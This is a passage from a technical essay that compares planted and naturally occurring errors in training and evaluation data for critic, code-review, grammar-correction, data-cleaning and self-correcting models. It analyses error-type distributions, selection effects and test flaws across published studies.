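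Nobody compared the types of planted and natural bugs. The paper lists as a key limitation that the planted bugs are distributed quite differently from natural errors, and says in an appendix that one version of CriticGPT learned to leave out many types of error that were rarer among the planted bugs. It gives no categories or counts for either claim.

A shared taxonomy would have supplied this missing information. The researchers could have pooled a few hundred bugs from both sets and sorted them by type, as *BugPilot* later did for repository bugs. They could then have identified the types the critic was learning to ignore and asked contractors to plant more of them. They could also have checked whether planted bugs were still harder and more severe than detected bugs of the same type.

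### Errors that somebody has noticed

Even with a taxonomy, the result would have been hard to interpret, because detected bugs aren't a random sample of ChatGPT's bugs. If a type makes up a share *p* of all natural errors and raters notice a share *d* of that type, then:

noticed share = *p* × *d* / (sum of *p* × *d* over all types)

Suppose half of a model's errors are wrong constants and half are overlooked cases, and raters notice 80% of the wrong constants but only 20% of the overlooked cases. Wrong constants will then make up 80% of the natural set. A planted set with the model's true mix would be at a total variation distance of 0.30 from the natural set, while one with 80% wrong constants would seem to match it perfectly.

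CriticGPT's planted bugs went through the opposite selection, since contractors kept bugs that a critic had missed. Suppose the critic finds 90% of wrong constants and 30% of overlooked cases, and contractors also start from an even mix. Under the one-in-three rule, 27% of the wrong constants and 97% of the overlooked cases survive, so wrong constants make up 22% of the planted set. The distance from the noticed natural errors is now 0.58, although both sets started from the same mix.

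The way the bugs were selected also confounds any comparison of difficulty. A person had already caught the detected bugs once, as McAleese and colleagues point out, while a critic had missed the planted ones, so the planted set would probably look harder even if planting made no difference.

There is some evidence of how much raters overlook. The researchers ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers, mostly not code, that a first rater had called flawless. Where it reported a problem, contractors agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second rater marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers that far. (The 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, so it isn't the error rate of all the answers.)

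OpenAI's later code reviewer has a similar limitation. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) tested it on problems that an earlier review model had reported and people had confirmed, so the test set can't include bugs the earlier model missed. The reviewer found known problems more often in human-written code than in code by OpenAI's Codex, which the researchers suggest may reflect a shift in distribution. The earlier model may also have caught a different mix of bugs in each kind of code, but the results aren't broken down by bug type, which would help to check this.

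Training a model to plant more natural bugs doesn't remove this selection. McAleese and colleagues left such training to future work. Chen and colleagues trained a model on reversed bug fixes, which include only bugs that developers knew about.

### Getting a less selective natural set

The most direct remedy is to draw outputs at random and have experts review each one in full. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) did the reviewing part for CELS, one of their five expert-annotated datasets. CELS contains 452 arguments by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 about law, surgery and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language. At least two experts judged every sentence.

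Of the 4,843 sentences, 1,896 counted as flawed and 890 as ambiguous because only one expert had objected. In surgery, 598 counted as flawed and 479 as ambiguous. Even experts who read every sentence notice different errors, or disagree about what an error is. Leaving out the ambiguous sentences, as the researchers did when testing models, again selects to some extent for errors that experts agree on. The mix of errors also differs from that in ordinary answers, because the models had to argue for both the right and the wrong answer to each question.

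Two independent reviews make it possible to estimate how many errors both reviewers missed. If each finds 60 errors of some type and 40 are the same, each has found two thirds of the other's errors. The total is about 60 × 60 / 40 = 90, of which they found 80 between them. Doing this for each type roughly corrects its share of all errors. The estimate will be too low if some errors are hard for everyone to find, which is likely.

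The other four datasets in *FindTheFlaws* show how differently errors can enter a set:

| Dataset | Source of the errors | Selection |
|---|---|---|
| Modified TheoremQA | GPT-4 planted them in expert solutions | Researchers checked and revised each one |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | GPT-4 argued for wrong answers, and experts revised most of the arguments | Subtle enough to fool non-experts |
| Python650 | GPT-4 planted bugs in people's programs | Tests confirmed the bug, and GPT-4 then failed to spot it |
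| Adversarial MedQA | GPT-4's own answers to medical exam questions | Chosen so that 80% were wrong |

Python650's filter is stricter than CriticGPT's because the model got only one try at finding each bug. A bug that the model finds 90% of the time would pass Python650's filter 10% of the time and CriticGPT's 27% of the time.

Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that their error types may differ from those of, say, deceptive models or models trained to debate. They don't classify the errors. The natural errors in the table are medical, while the planted ones are in science, maths and code, so a difference in how well models find them is weak evidence about the effect of planting.

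For code, researchers can also run every output through tests and collect all the failures, whether or not a reader would have noticed them. *ExecuCritic* (2026) describes a critic trained with test results instead of planted bugs. The paper sorts the coding model's remaining failures on 250 programming problems into seven types. The critic reduced failures of all seven types, most of all errors in imports and library calls, which fell by 34% in relative terms. These errors are all natural, but like the repository sets, they exclude bugs that tests miss.

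An option that takes less work is to select planted and natural bugs in the same way. Contractors could mix planted bugs into the ordinary rating queue and keep only the ones that raters notice. The comparison would then be fair, although it would cover only noticeable errors.

### What the 63% preference rate shows

CriticGPT worked on natural errors. On the detected bugs, contractors preferred its critiques to human ones in 62.8% of comparisons. The paper gives a 69% confidence interval of 60.5–65.1%, so a 95% interval would be about 58–67%. On planted bugs, contractors preferred model critiques more than 80% of the time.

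This is good evidence that the critic was useful, but not that the planted bugs resembled natural ones. A preference rate compares two reviewers on the same errors, and one reviewer can be better whatever the mix of error types. Suppose a critic finds 90% of wrong constants and 50% of overlooked cases, while people find 60% and 40%. If 80% of the planted bugs are wrong constants and 20% are overlooked cases, the critic finds 82% of them and people find 56%. If the natural mix is the reverse, the two distributions are 0.60 apart, but the critic still finds more bugs than people do, 58% to 44%.

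The drop from 80% to 63% doesn't measure the mismatch either. Human reviewers do better on detected bugs, which leaves the model critic less room to beat them. Contractors also judged style, brevity and false alarms, not just the bugs found.

The paper's comparison of CriticGPT with a version of ChatGPT trained with a similar amount of data and computing power is more informative. CriticGPT caught more of the detected bugs than this version did and raised fewer spurious problems, so training on critiques of mostly planted bugs did transfer. However, the fully trained ChatGPT could be more comprehensive on these bugs than CriticGPT was without its extra search step. The researchers attribute this to CriticGPT's caution and smaller training budget, but the error types it had learned to leave out may also have contributed.

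### Real and planted bugs in the same hardware designs

Mahmud's RTLReviewBench (November 2026) avoids several of these problems. Its reviewers read code in Verilog, a language for describing circuits. The real bugs in its matched comparison come from a collection in *What Do RTL Repair Benchmarks Actually Measure?* (Zhu and Ranawat, 2026). That collection includes every model-written design that compiled but failed its tests, so nobody had to notice the bugs first. Each planted bug is a single change to the correct version of the same design, such as a plus changed to a minus.

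As reported earlier, twelve models missed 28 of 504 real bugs (5.6%) and 9 of 504 planted ones (1.8%). They wrongly rejected correct designs about equally often in both runs (22% and 21%), so the gap isn't due to the models being more suspicious in one run.

The gap is less certain than it would be with 504 independent judgements, because twelve models judged the same 42 real bugs. Mahmud's significance test (p < 0.001) treats the twelve verdicts on each bug as independent, so it overstates the evidence if a few hard designs caused most of the misses. Resampling whole designs would show by how much. One model, Llama 3.3 70B, accounts for 9 of the 28 misses and 4 of the 9. Without it the difference is still clear, at 19 and 5 out of 462, and its direction holds for ten of the twelve models.

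The types of planted bug matter a great deal here. Mahmud breaks down the misses for the full planted set of 50 designs, which includes the 42:

| Planted change | Bugs | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the two outcomes of a choice | 10 | 6 of 120 (5.0%) |
| The other five kinds of change | 40 | 4 of 480 (0.8%) |

A planted set of only swapped outcomes might have been about as hard as the real bugs, while a set without any would have looked much easier. The 5.0% miss rate is very uncertain because it is based on only six misses (95% interval 1.9–10.6%), but it suggests that the result is specific to this mix of changes rather than true of planted bugs in general. The real bugs have no type labels, so we can't tell how much of the gap a better mix would close.

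The choice of model to plant the bugs also affects how often they get fixed. In *Precise Debugging Benchmark*, three models planted bugs through the same pipeline. Debugging models fixed 83% of the bugs planted by GPT-5.1-Codex and 68% of those planted by Claude Sonnet 4.5.

An error distribution also doesn't show how much of the code is correct. Across Mahmud's 114 designs, the models missed 59 bugs but rejected correct code 325 times. GPT-4.1 missed only two bugs but rejected 59% of the correct designs. A critic trained only on faulty code can easily learn to expect a fault.

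*PreciseCoder* (2026) tests this with models that repair code. Its training data was 5,274 programs, all with planted bugs. When 1,055 correct programs were added, the resulting models left correct code alone 72–74% of the time, compared with 48–52% for the paper's main method. The models trained with these added programs were somewhat worse at repairing faulty programs than models trained only on test results (50.6% against 55.1% for the smaller model, and 61.3% against 63.9% for the larger).

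### When the test is wrong

Using tests to find natural errors works only if the tests are right. Mahmud inspected designs that had failed very few checks and found the six false "bugs" mentioned earlier. Three differed from the reference only in how the simulation started up. The other three had correct logic but contained an explicit delay too long for the test's clock.

These six cases accounted for half of the apparent misses and also created a false pattern. Most models seemed to miss 30–50% of the bugs from one fine-tuned code generator, as if they had trouble finding that generator's errors. All of these misses came from the three delay cases, and once Mahmud removed them, nine of the twelve models missed none. In a comparison of planted and natural bugs, the unaudited data would have made natural bugs look even harder to find than they are.

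Zhu and Ranawat found the same problem on a larger scale in repaired designs. They checked 158 repairs by GPT-5.5 with both simulation and formal proof, which covers all possible inputs under stated starting conditions. Simulation failed 39 repairs that the proof showed to be correct, because of how the test handled resets and the first clock cycle. Skipping just the first comparison reversed one of their findings. Giving the model the specification had seemed to lower its success rate by 11.4 percentage points, but with that comparison skipped, it raised the rate by 7.6 points.

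A model's failure can also come from a flaw in the task. *RTL-BenchMT* (2026) reports that about 5–10% of the tasks in several hardware benchmarks are ambiguous, and that many of the tasks models always fail are flawed. In the benchmark VerilogEval, the flaws are mostly in the descriptions of behaviour and the diagrams. An annotator would probably label the resulting failures as misread specifications, which would inflate that category in the natural set only.

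### Hardware bugs under one taxonomy

Meng, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *VeriBugBench*, provide the comparison of types that RTLReviewBench lacks, though for human bugs. They studied 1,298 bug-fix commits from 300 Verilog projects and turned common fixes around to get 19 ways of planting a bug. One program then labelled the edits in both sets by the part of the code they changed. These are the shares in percent at the level of whole statements:

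| Part of the code | Real fixes | Planted bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment | 29.2 | 44.7 |
| `if` statement | 24.8 | 40.4 |
| Declaration of a name | 26.1 | 1.4 |
| Process block | 9.8 | 6.1 |
| `case` statement | 7.8 | 6.7 |
| Everything else | 2.3 | 0.7 |

The total variation distance between the planted and real edits is about 0.31. Each set has thousands of edits, so the difference can't be due to chance. Most of it comes from declarations, which account for a quarter of the real edits and almost none of the planted ones. Meng and colleagues attribute the differences to their rule of changing one place at a time. A real fix may have to declare a new signal in one place and use it in another.

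At the finer level of expressions, the sets look more alike. Ordinary operators such as plus and "and" make up 43.4% of the real edits and 43.6% of the planted ones, and access to parts of a signal makes up 17.8% and 26.5%. A report of only the expression level would have hidden the missing declarations. (This doesn't contradict the rule about merging categories, because the two levels classify different sets of edits.)

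Selection affects these sets too, because the real fixes cover only bugs that developers noticed, and the planted set includes only the 2,608 of 7,358 bugs that changed a design's output in simulation. The categories describe where the code changed rather than what went wrong, so a careless slip and a misunderstood specification can get the same label.

The same program could label Mahmud's 42 pairs of real and planted bugs. With six equally common categories and 42 bugs per set, chance alone would produce a distance of about 0.19 between the two sets, so only a large difference in types would be detectable.

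## Learner essays and data tables: generators built to match error frequencies

Several large collections of language learners' essays have each error marked and sorted by type. Researchers can use them to train a generator on natural errors, try to match the natural frequency of each type, and measure how much the generator's frequencies differ from the natural ones.

### Why a learned generator misses the natural mix

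An early attempt by Kasewa, Stenetorp and Riedel (2018), in *Wronging a Right*, ran a translation model backwards. Instead of turning faulty English into correct English, it learned from corrected exam scripts how to turn correct sentences into faulty ones. The team had it add errors to sentences from another source, the English Vocabulary Profile, and labelled samples by hand. These are the shares in percent among errors that involve a part of speech, with a range for the three ways of choosing the model's output:

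| Part of speech | Learners | Planted errors |
|---|---|---|
| Verb | 34 | 16–26 |
| Preposition | 18 | 10–16 |
| Determiner (such as "a" or "the") | 16 | 6–10 |
| Noun | 13 | 35–43 |
| Pronoun | 7 | 1–3 |
| Adjective | 3 | 12–16 |
| All others | 8 | 5–7 |

The total variation distance between the planted errors and the learners' errors, calculated from the published shares, is 0.34 to 0.38 for the three methods. Spelling mistakes made up 11% of learner errors but only 1–4% of the planted ones.

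Kasewa and colleagues suggest that the model favours common parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs. This fits the result for nouns, but not for verbs, whose share fell, or adjectives, whose share at least quadrupled. Their explanation for spelling is more convincing. The model had learned to misspell particular words in particular ways, and those words were less common in the new sentences. They add that they may have labelled errors differently from the annotators of the exam scripts. The new sentences may also have contained more nouns and adjectives than the scripts.

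The methods for choosing the model's output probably also distorted the mix of errors. One always took the most likely next word, another searched for the most likely sentence, and the third drew words at random after raising each probability to the 20th power and rescaling. If two errors have probabilities of 55% and 45%, this third method picks the first about 98% of the time. Even a model that had learned the natural frequencies perfectly could therefore produce too many of the common errors.

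The planted errors still looked human. An evaluator who saw 50 planted and 50 real sentences identified at most 28% of the planted ones. Adding the planted errors to the training data also raised the best detector's F0.5 score (a version of F1 that gives precision more weight) on exam scripts from 48.2 to 55.6.

### Choosing the type before writing the error

A generator can match its target error frequencies more closely if a program draws the error type before the model writes the error, as suggested earlier for GPT-4's student bugs. Stahlberg and Kumar (2021), in *Synthetic Data Generation for Grammatical Error Correction with Tagged Corruption Models*, drew from 25 error types at their natural frequencies and had a model add an error of the chosen type to each sentence. When the model selected the type itself, it produced mostly punctuation errors.

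A model asked for one type of error may produce another. For the sentence "There were a lot of sheep", the model wrote "sheeps" whether it was asked for an error in morphology, noun inflection, verb inflection or spelling. The error frequencies in the finished set can therefore differ from those the researcher requested.

Matching natural error frequencies didn't matter much for general training, and having a variety of error types seems to have mattered more. Stahlberg and Kumar pre-trained correction models on 200 million sentences with planted errors. The final F0.5 was 54.7 with natural frequencies, 54.5 with all types equally common, and 51.4 without any control over error types.

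### Synthetic essays with labelled errors

*Error-Supervised Synthetic Learner Writing for Automated Essay Scoring* describes a generator that writes whole essays with errors, to train programs that grade learners' writing. The generator is the language model Qwen2-7B-Instruct, trained on real essays in which a tag around each error gave its type and correction. Its input was the writing task and the essay's score or proficiency level. After training, it wrote a new essay for each task and score in the training data, and a program removed the tags but left the errors. The real and generated essays therefore have the same tasks and spread of scores, which makes comparing them fairer than most such comparisons.

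The study used three collections of essays separately:

- **CLC FCE** contains exam answers scored from 0 to 20. People labelled the errors with 77 types.
- **Write & Improve** contains practice texts at levels from A1 (beginner) to C2 (the most advanced). People corrected the texts, and a program called ERRANT labelled the changes.
- **ELLIPSE** contains essays scored from 1 to 5. One program, GECToR, corrected them and ERRANT labelled the changes.

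ERRANT compares a text with its correction. *BLiSS 1.0* (2025) explains that ERRANT's codes record whether something was missing, was unnecessary or needed replacing, and what kind of word or error it was.

Jensen-Shannon divergence between the real and synthetic errors was below 0.25 at most levels and scores, and mostly below 0.10 for CLC FCE. The paper doesn't give the base of the logarithm, so these values may not be in bits. Divergence was highest at the top and bottom of the scales, where there were few essays, and chance could account for some of that. For example, two sets of 200 errors drawn at random from the same 50 equally common types would diverge by about 0.09 bits on average. Readers therefore need the number of errors at each level to interpret these values.

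The paper also lists the types with the largest gaps, this time for each collection as a whole. The shares are percentages of all errors:

| Collection | Type of error | Real | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLC FCE | Missing punctuation | 5.6 | 9.0 |
| | Missing determiner | 5.4 | 8.4 |
| | Unnecessary punctuation | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| | Spelling confusion | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Write & Improve | Missing determiner | 5.1 | 8.5 |
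| | Wrong noun | 13.2 | 15.8 |
| | Wrong preposition | 5.4 | 3.9 |
| | Spelling | 6.1 | 4.8 |
| ELLIPSE | Missing punctuation | 14.2 | 31.1 |
| | Orthography (such as spacing) | 6.2 | 11.7 |
| | Other replacements | 6.8 | 3.5 |
| | Spelling | 6.8 | 4.1 |

In ELLIPSE, the two over-represented types alone bring the total variation distance to at least 0.22. In all three collections, the generator left out too many small items, such as commas and articles, and made too few spelling mistakes. Kasewa's much older model also made too few spelling mistakes.

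The paper concludes that the main mismatches come from over-represented types, because the largest increases exceed the largest decreases. But the shares add up to 100%, so the increases and decreases are equal in total, even if the decreases are spread over many types. Some of the decreases are larger in relative terms. In CLC FCE, missing punctuation rose to 1.6 times its natural share, while spelling confusions fell to about a third of theirs.

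### When the generator and the labels share a bias

The generator labelled the synthetic errors itself, while ERRANT and GECToR labelled only real essays. The comparison therefore partly tests whether the generator can imitate the labels it learned from.

If GECToR flags many optional commas in ELLIPSE as missing, the generator will learn to tag about as many comma errors in its own essays. The two distributions will then agree, although both overstate the number of comma errors. An error type that GECToR overlooks will be missing from both sets of labels, and the distributions will match just as closely.

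The tags are also sometimes wrong. In one synthetic exam answer, the generator wrote "I would prefer staying" and tagged "staying" as an error, although the phrase is correct. The paper reports that tags occasionally give the wrong error type. These mistakes don't affect the essay scorer, which isn't given the tags, but they affect the measured distributions.

Removing the tags and running ERRANT on both sets would treat them the same way, but any bias in ERRANT or in the program that supplies the corrections would remain. In *To Err Is Human, but Llamas Can Learn It Too*, Luhtaru, Purason and colleagues (2024) avoided such tools for Estonian by applying one scheme by hand to 100 sentences from real learners and 100 from each of several generators. They added labels for changes that weren't proper learner errors, such as swapped synonyms and accidental corrections. They left out sentences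 with random changes to letters and words because few of those changes fitted any category.

### How many errors, and of which type

The synthetic essays generally had fewer errors per 100 words than the real ones, though the gap tended to narrow at higher levels and almost vanished at C2 in Write & Improve. Jensen-Shannon divergence doesn't measure this gap, since it would still be zero if a generator made exactly half as many errors of every type.

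*Dango* (2026), a study of second-language learning in a language model, pairs Jensen-Shannon divergence with a measure calculated from the raw error rates. Researchers can also control the mix of error types and the overall error rate separately when planting errors. *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias* (2026) describes drawing error types in the proportions found in learner writing, while setting the overall error rate at 5%, 10%, 20% or 30%.

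Do, Kontak and Sachan (2026), in *SWIM*, show how far density and type can come apart. They compared low-scoring school essays with imitations by two models, using the same automatic checker for all of them. The first three columns are errors per 100 words, and the last is the total variation distance calculated from them:

| Writer | Grammar | Spelling | Capital letters | Distance from real mix |
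|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real students | 1.04 | 4.22 | 0.65 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, by prompting | 1.15 | 6.31 | 12.57 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on real essays | 0.16 | 1.01 | 0.00 | 0.15 |

Claude came close to the real rate of grammar errors but put wrong capital letters throughout its essays. The trained model had a much more natural mix of errors, but made only a fifth as many as the students. It would score well on a comparison of error types alone, even though its essays were far too clean for weak writers. Its rate of grammar errors was 84% below the real rate for low-scoring essays, but only 5% below for high-scoring ones.

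### Did the labelled errors improve scoring?

To test the synthetic essays, the author of the error-supervision study trained the small language model BERT to score essays, then tested it on real essays it hadn't seen. A second generator, trained on the same essays without error labels, provided a baseline. These are the results with the larger training sets (1,725 to 3,480 essays):

| Training essays | CLC FCE: average error in points | Write & Improve: correct level | ELLIPSE: average error in points |
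|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 1.84 | 72.7% | 0.36 |
| Synthetic, with error labels | 1.81 | 69.8% | 0.43 |
| Synthetic, without error labels | 1.97 | 58.8% | 0.44 |

The error labels helped a lot on Write & Improve, somewhat on CLC FCE and hardly at all on ELLIPSE, where the error frequencies matched least closely. With only 50 to 200 training essays, the results were mixed. The larger comparisons were each run only once, so the smaller differences could be noise.

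These results show that the labels can make synthetic essays more useful, but we can't tell whether a closer match of error types was the reason, because the study reports no error distribution for the essays generated without labels. Running the same labelling program on both synthetic sets would show whether the labels improved the match.

### Errors in data tables

In data tables, an error's location matters as well as its type, because some columns have far more errors than others. TableEG, the generator in *Towards Practical Benchmarking of Data Cleaning Techniques*, is a version of the language model Llama 3.1 8B trained on real tables with labelled errors. It plants four types of error: outliers, missing values, broken rules (such as two records that contradict each other) and broken patterns (such as a date in the wrong format).

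The researchers compared it with GPT-3.5 and with BART, a rule-based error generator that has nothing to do with the summarising model of the same name. BART might turn a film's length from "142 min" into "142 mix", while TableEG might produce "521 min". The table gives Jensen-Shannon divergence, where lower is better, and the weighted Jaccard similarity between the columns affected, where higher is better. The published figures appear to be percentages, converted here to a scale from 0 to 1:

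| Generator | Flights: divergence | Flights: column similarity | Beers: divergence | Beers: column similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TableEG | 0.08 | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.05 |
| BART | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.16 |

TableEG was clearly the closest on both tables, but a column similarity of 0.40 on Beers is still a poor match. The model had trained on other parts of both tables, and the paper gives no such figures for the two test tables it had not trained on.

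The paper is also unclear about what the divergence measures, because it introduces the measure under a heading about columns but defines it over error types. If it compares types, a good match is partly built in, since the user sets the proportion of each type in advance and the program keeps requesting errors until it has enough. Columns are a better test because TableEG, rather than the user, chooses the cell for each error.

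A third measure checks whether planted errors change a value in the same way as real ones. TableEG scored 78%, against about 50% for each rival. But the measure uses TableEG's own internal representation of the text, which may favour the kinds of change TableEG learned to make. The shared labels in ELLIPSE pose a similar problem.

The researchers also ran error detectors on real and planted errors in four tables. In two of them, the best detector, Raha, had similar F1 scores on both kinds of error (0.88 on planted and 0.81 on real errors in Flights, 0.87 and 0.92 in Movie). In the other two, the planted errors were noticeably easier to detect (0.96 and 0.84 in Company, 0.59 and 0.36 in Marketing).

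### Gaps that cancel across subgroups

A generator can match the natural distribution overall and be wrong for every group of writers. In this invented example, each group has 100 natural and 100 planted errors:

| Type of error | Beginners, natural | Beginners, planted | Advanced, natural | Advanced, planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 60 | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| Word choice | 40 | 60 | 80 | 60 |

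The generator has ignored the writer's level and given everyone the average mix of errors. Both sets contain 80 spelling errors and 120 word-choice errors overall, so the total variation distance between them is zero, but within each level it is 0.20. An essay scorer trained on the planted set couldn't learn that frequent spelling errors suggest a beginner.

The gaps cancel because the overall difference for each type is the average of the differences within the groups, and here one is −20 points and the other is +20. If both sets have the same share of their errors in each group, the overall distance cannot exceed the average distance within the groups.

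If those shares differ, the planted and natural sets can match within each level but differ overall. Suppose the generator matches the mix of error types at both levels but makes only 50 errors for beginners, 30 of them in spelling. The planted set then has 50 spelling errors out of 150, or 33%, compared with 40% in the natural set. The distance is 0.07 overall and zero within each group, so a difference in error density looks like a difference in error type. The table of over- and under-represented types combines all levels, so this could explain part of the spelling shortfall in the synthetic essays if weaker writers make more of the spelling errors.

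Data tables have the same problem with error types and columns. If the real errors are missing prices and misspelled names, a generator that produces missing names and misspelled prices can still match how often each type occurs and how many errors each column contains. The mismatch shows up only when each combination of type and column is counted.

Comparing each group separately also raises the noise floor. With 20 equally common error types, splitting each set of 1,000 errors into five levels of 200 roughly doubles it, from about 0.08 to 0.17.

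Some learner groups may have no natural errors to match. Qwaider, Alhafni and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Arabic Automated Essay Scoring with Synthetic Data and Error Injection*, based their target frequencies for each level on 214 real Arabic essays. Only seven were at level A2, 11 were at C1 and none were at A1 or C2, yet the synthetic set has about 500 essays at A1 and another 500 or so at C2. GPT-4o also followed the targets poorly. When it had to plant all the error types at once, the similarity to the natural distribution never exceeded 20%. Similarity reached 86% when the researchers used fewer types per essay or dropped the types that GPT-4o handled badly, but dropping types means the synthetic essays contain fewer kinds of error.

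Separating the groups matters most when their natural errors differ substantially. In another experiment, Stahlberg and Kumar trained correction models on errors planted at the frequencies of beginner, intermediate or advanced learners, and found little difference between the models on most tests. Native speakers make more punctuation and spelling errors and fewer determiner errors than learners. On native speakers' sentences, a model trained with native frequencies had an F0.5 of 42.9, compared with 38.0–39.1 for the three models trained with learner frequencies.

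## Arithmetic and proofs: matched error types that still behave differently

Arithmetic allows a stricter comparison than essays or data tables, because a program can check whether a planted error exactly matches one a model made, down to the digit. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* makes this comparison for multiplication. The researchers planted errors in worked solutions to teach small models to notice and correct their own mistakes.

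### Six ways to plant an arithmetic error

The task was to multiply two four-digit numbers step by step. A typical solution has seven steps, four that multiply by a single digit and three that add up the results. The researchers trained two models on correct solutions, read through the mistakes they still made, and wrote six planting rules:

| Planted error | Probability in an addition | Probability in other steps |
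|---|---|---|
| Add or omit a carry | 50% | 0% |
| Replace two neighbouring digits | 20% | 40% |
| Replace one digit with any other | 12.5% | 25% |
| Replace one digit with one at most 2 away | 12.5% | 25% |
| Shift the result by up to 10 | 2.5% | 5% |
| Shift the result by up to 100 | 2.5% | 5% |

The carry rule finds a column that adds up to 9 or 10 and swaps one total for the other. In 9,872 + 86,380, the leading column is 8 plus a carried 1, which makes 9. Treating that 9 as a 10 turns the correct 96,252 into 106,252.

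The error types come from natural errors, but the researchers chose the probability of each type by repeatedly adjusting the probabilities to raise the final accuracy of gemma-2-2b, a model they left out of the main experiment. The mix that trains best may differ from the mix of errors that models produce.

### Training a model to notice a planted step

The main experiment used Qwen2.5-Math, gemma-3 and Llama-3.2, each with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. The researchers trained one copy of each model on correct solutions only, and another on data in which 20% of the solutions contained one to four planted errors at random steps. Each error was followed by the words "Ah! I made a mistake" and then the correct step. Training required the model to predict the admission and the correction but not the error, so it didn't directly teach the model to make mistakes.

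Checking a multiplication step is about as hard as doing it, and that alone might explain a failure. The researchers therefore added 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles, where checking a move is much easier than finding one. Half of the planted Sudoku errors were invalid moves, such as repeating a number in a row. The other half filled a cell that still had more than one candidate.

### What the exact match shows

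To measure coverage, the researchers collected about 100 faulty multiplications from each model trained on correct solutions. They took the first wrong step in each and had the planting program generate 10,000 wrong versions of that step. The model's actual error was among them in 95.3% of cases for Qwen2.5, 96.0% for Llama-3.2 and 99.0% for gemma-3. They did not measure coverage for Sudoku.

Making 10,000 attempts makes an exact match easier to get. An error that the program plants once in 2,000 attempts has a 99% chance of appearing at least once. In a five-digit sum, the program makes any particular replacement of two neighbouring digits about once in 2,000 attempts. So the high coverage mainly shows that natural errors were small: a wrong carry, a slight shift, or one or two wrong digits side by side.

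The researchers also measured how often the program produced the model's exact error. It did so more than 15% of the time for 70% of Qwen2.5's errors and 30% of gemma-3's, which they take as evidence that the frequencies match too. But practically only a carry error can reach 15%, because the other rules spread their probability over dozens or hundreds of results. At least 70% of Qwen2.5's errors must therefore have been carry errors.

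Only about 21% of the planted errors involved a carry, since three of the seven steps are additions and half of the errors planted there involve one. The total variation distance between planted and natural errors is therefore at least 0.49 for Qwen2.5, but the same reasoning gives a minimum of only 0.09 for gemma-3. The planted set had excellent coverage of the error types, but its frequencies didn't match the natural ones for at least one model.

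### What happened on natural errors

In the test, each model continued a solution that broke off right after its first error. The researchers checked whether the next step admitted a mistake and whether the step after that was correct. The paper highlights these results:

| Model and task | Measure | Planted errors | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3, multiplication | Recognised | 83% | 20% |
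| Qwen2.5, multiplication | Recognised | 100% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | Corrected | 99% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | Recognised | 94% | 8% |

The natural errors came from the copy of each model trained on correct solutions, so they may differ slightly from the errors the tested copy would make. The test also doesn't measure a false-alarm rate, because every solution ended at an error.

The different mix of error types can't explain the drop for Qwen2.5. The model corrected 99% of all planted errors, and about a fifth of those were carry errors, so it must have corrected at least 95% of the planted carry errors. Carry errors made up at least 70% of the natural set. If the model had corrected those at the same rate, it would have corrected 67% of the natural errors even if it had failed on all the others, but it corrected only 40%.

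Sudoku has no coverage measurement, but this matters little because there are only two types of error, each making up half of the planted set. Qwen2.5 recognised 94% of the planted errors overall, so it must have recognised at least 88% of each type. No mix of the two types could bring that down to 8%. A different mix could still explain gemma-3's result, because the 17% of planted errors it missed could all be of one type that is common among its natural errors.

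Training on planted errors improved accuracy only slightly. It raised the share of correct multiplications by less than 5 percentage points. On Sudoku, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.2 gained about 10 points and gemma-3 gained nothing. Qwen2.5 recognised only 8% of natural Sudoku errors, so its gain probably didn't come entirely from catching mistakes, and it may have made fewer of them.

### The same type of error in a different problem

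The researchers' explanation is that natural errors depend on context. A model drops carries in particular sums that are hard for it, while the planting program picks steps regardless of how hard they are for the model.

In this invented example, all the errors in both sets are carry errors, so the total variation distance is zero. The model adds correctly in sums like 52 + 41, but when a column has already received a carry, as in 57 + 38, it carries once too often:

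| Kind of sum | Correct result | Result with the error | Planted errors | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like 52 + 41 | 93 | 103 | 99 | 0 |
| Like 57 + 38 | 95 | 105 | 1 | 100 |

Suppose the model checks a step by doing the sum again and comparing the results. It will catch 99 of the 100 planted errors, because it gets those sums right, but none of the natural ones, because it repeats its mistake and gets the same wrong answer.

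The real numbers for Qwen2.5 were probably almost as lopsided. The copy trained on correct solutions got 92% of the multiplications right, and each multiplication took seven steps, so it got about 99% of individual steps right. A randomly planted error would therefore nearly always fall on a step the model could do, whereas a natural error is by definition on a step it has just got wrong.

Consistent with this account, the models often repeated the same wrong step after generating an admission of error, and sampling their answers more randomly didn't help much. They seem to have still assigned the highest probability to the wrong step. Redoing the sum can't be the full explanation, though, because Qwen2.5 detected 78% of natural errors in multiplication.

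A comparison of error types could account for context by recording how often the model gets each planted error's step wrong on its own. Researchers could then plant carry errors only in steps the model usually gets wrong, keep the error types the same, and see whether recognition of natural errors improves, which the study didn't test.

It suggests instead that its results help explain the success of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on its own attempts. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't include a model trained that way. The researchers also tried prompting language models to plant more realistic errors, but in these early attempts the models often announced the mistake or made one that looked unnatural.

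### Balanced or natural frequencies

Some researchers plant rare error types in training data more often than they occur naturally, so that the model has enough examples to learn from.

*Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (Chi and Wang, 2026) takes this approach with logical reasoning. A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of just the final answer. To train one, Chi and Wang use a program that builds a correct chain of deductions, corrupts one step, and recalculates all the later steps as if the corrupted one were true. The error then spreads through the solution as a real one would. For most types of error, a logic program also confirms that the corrupted conclusion doesn't follow from the earlier steps.

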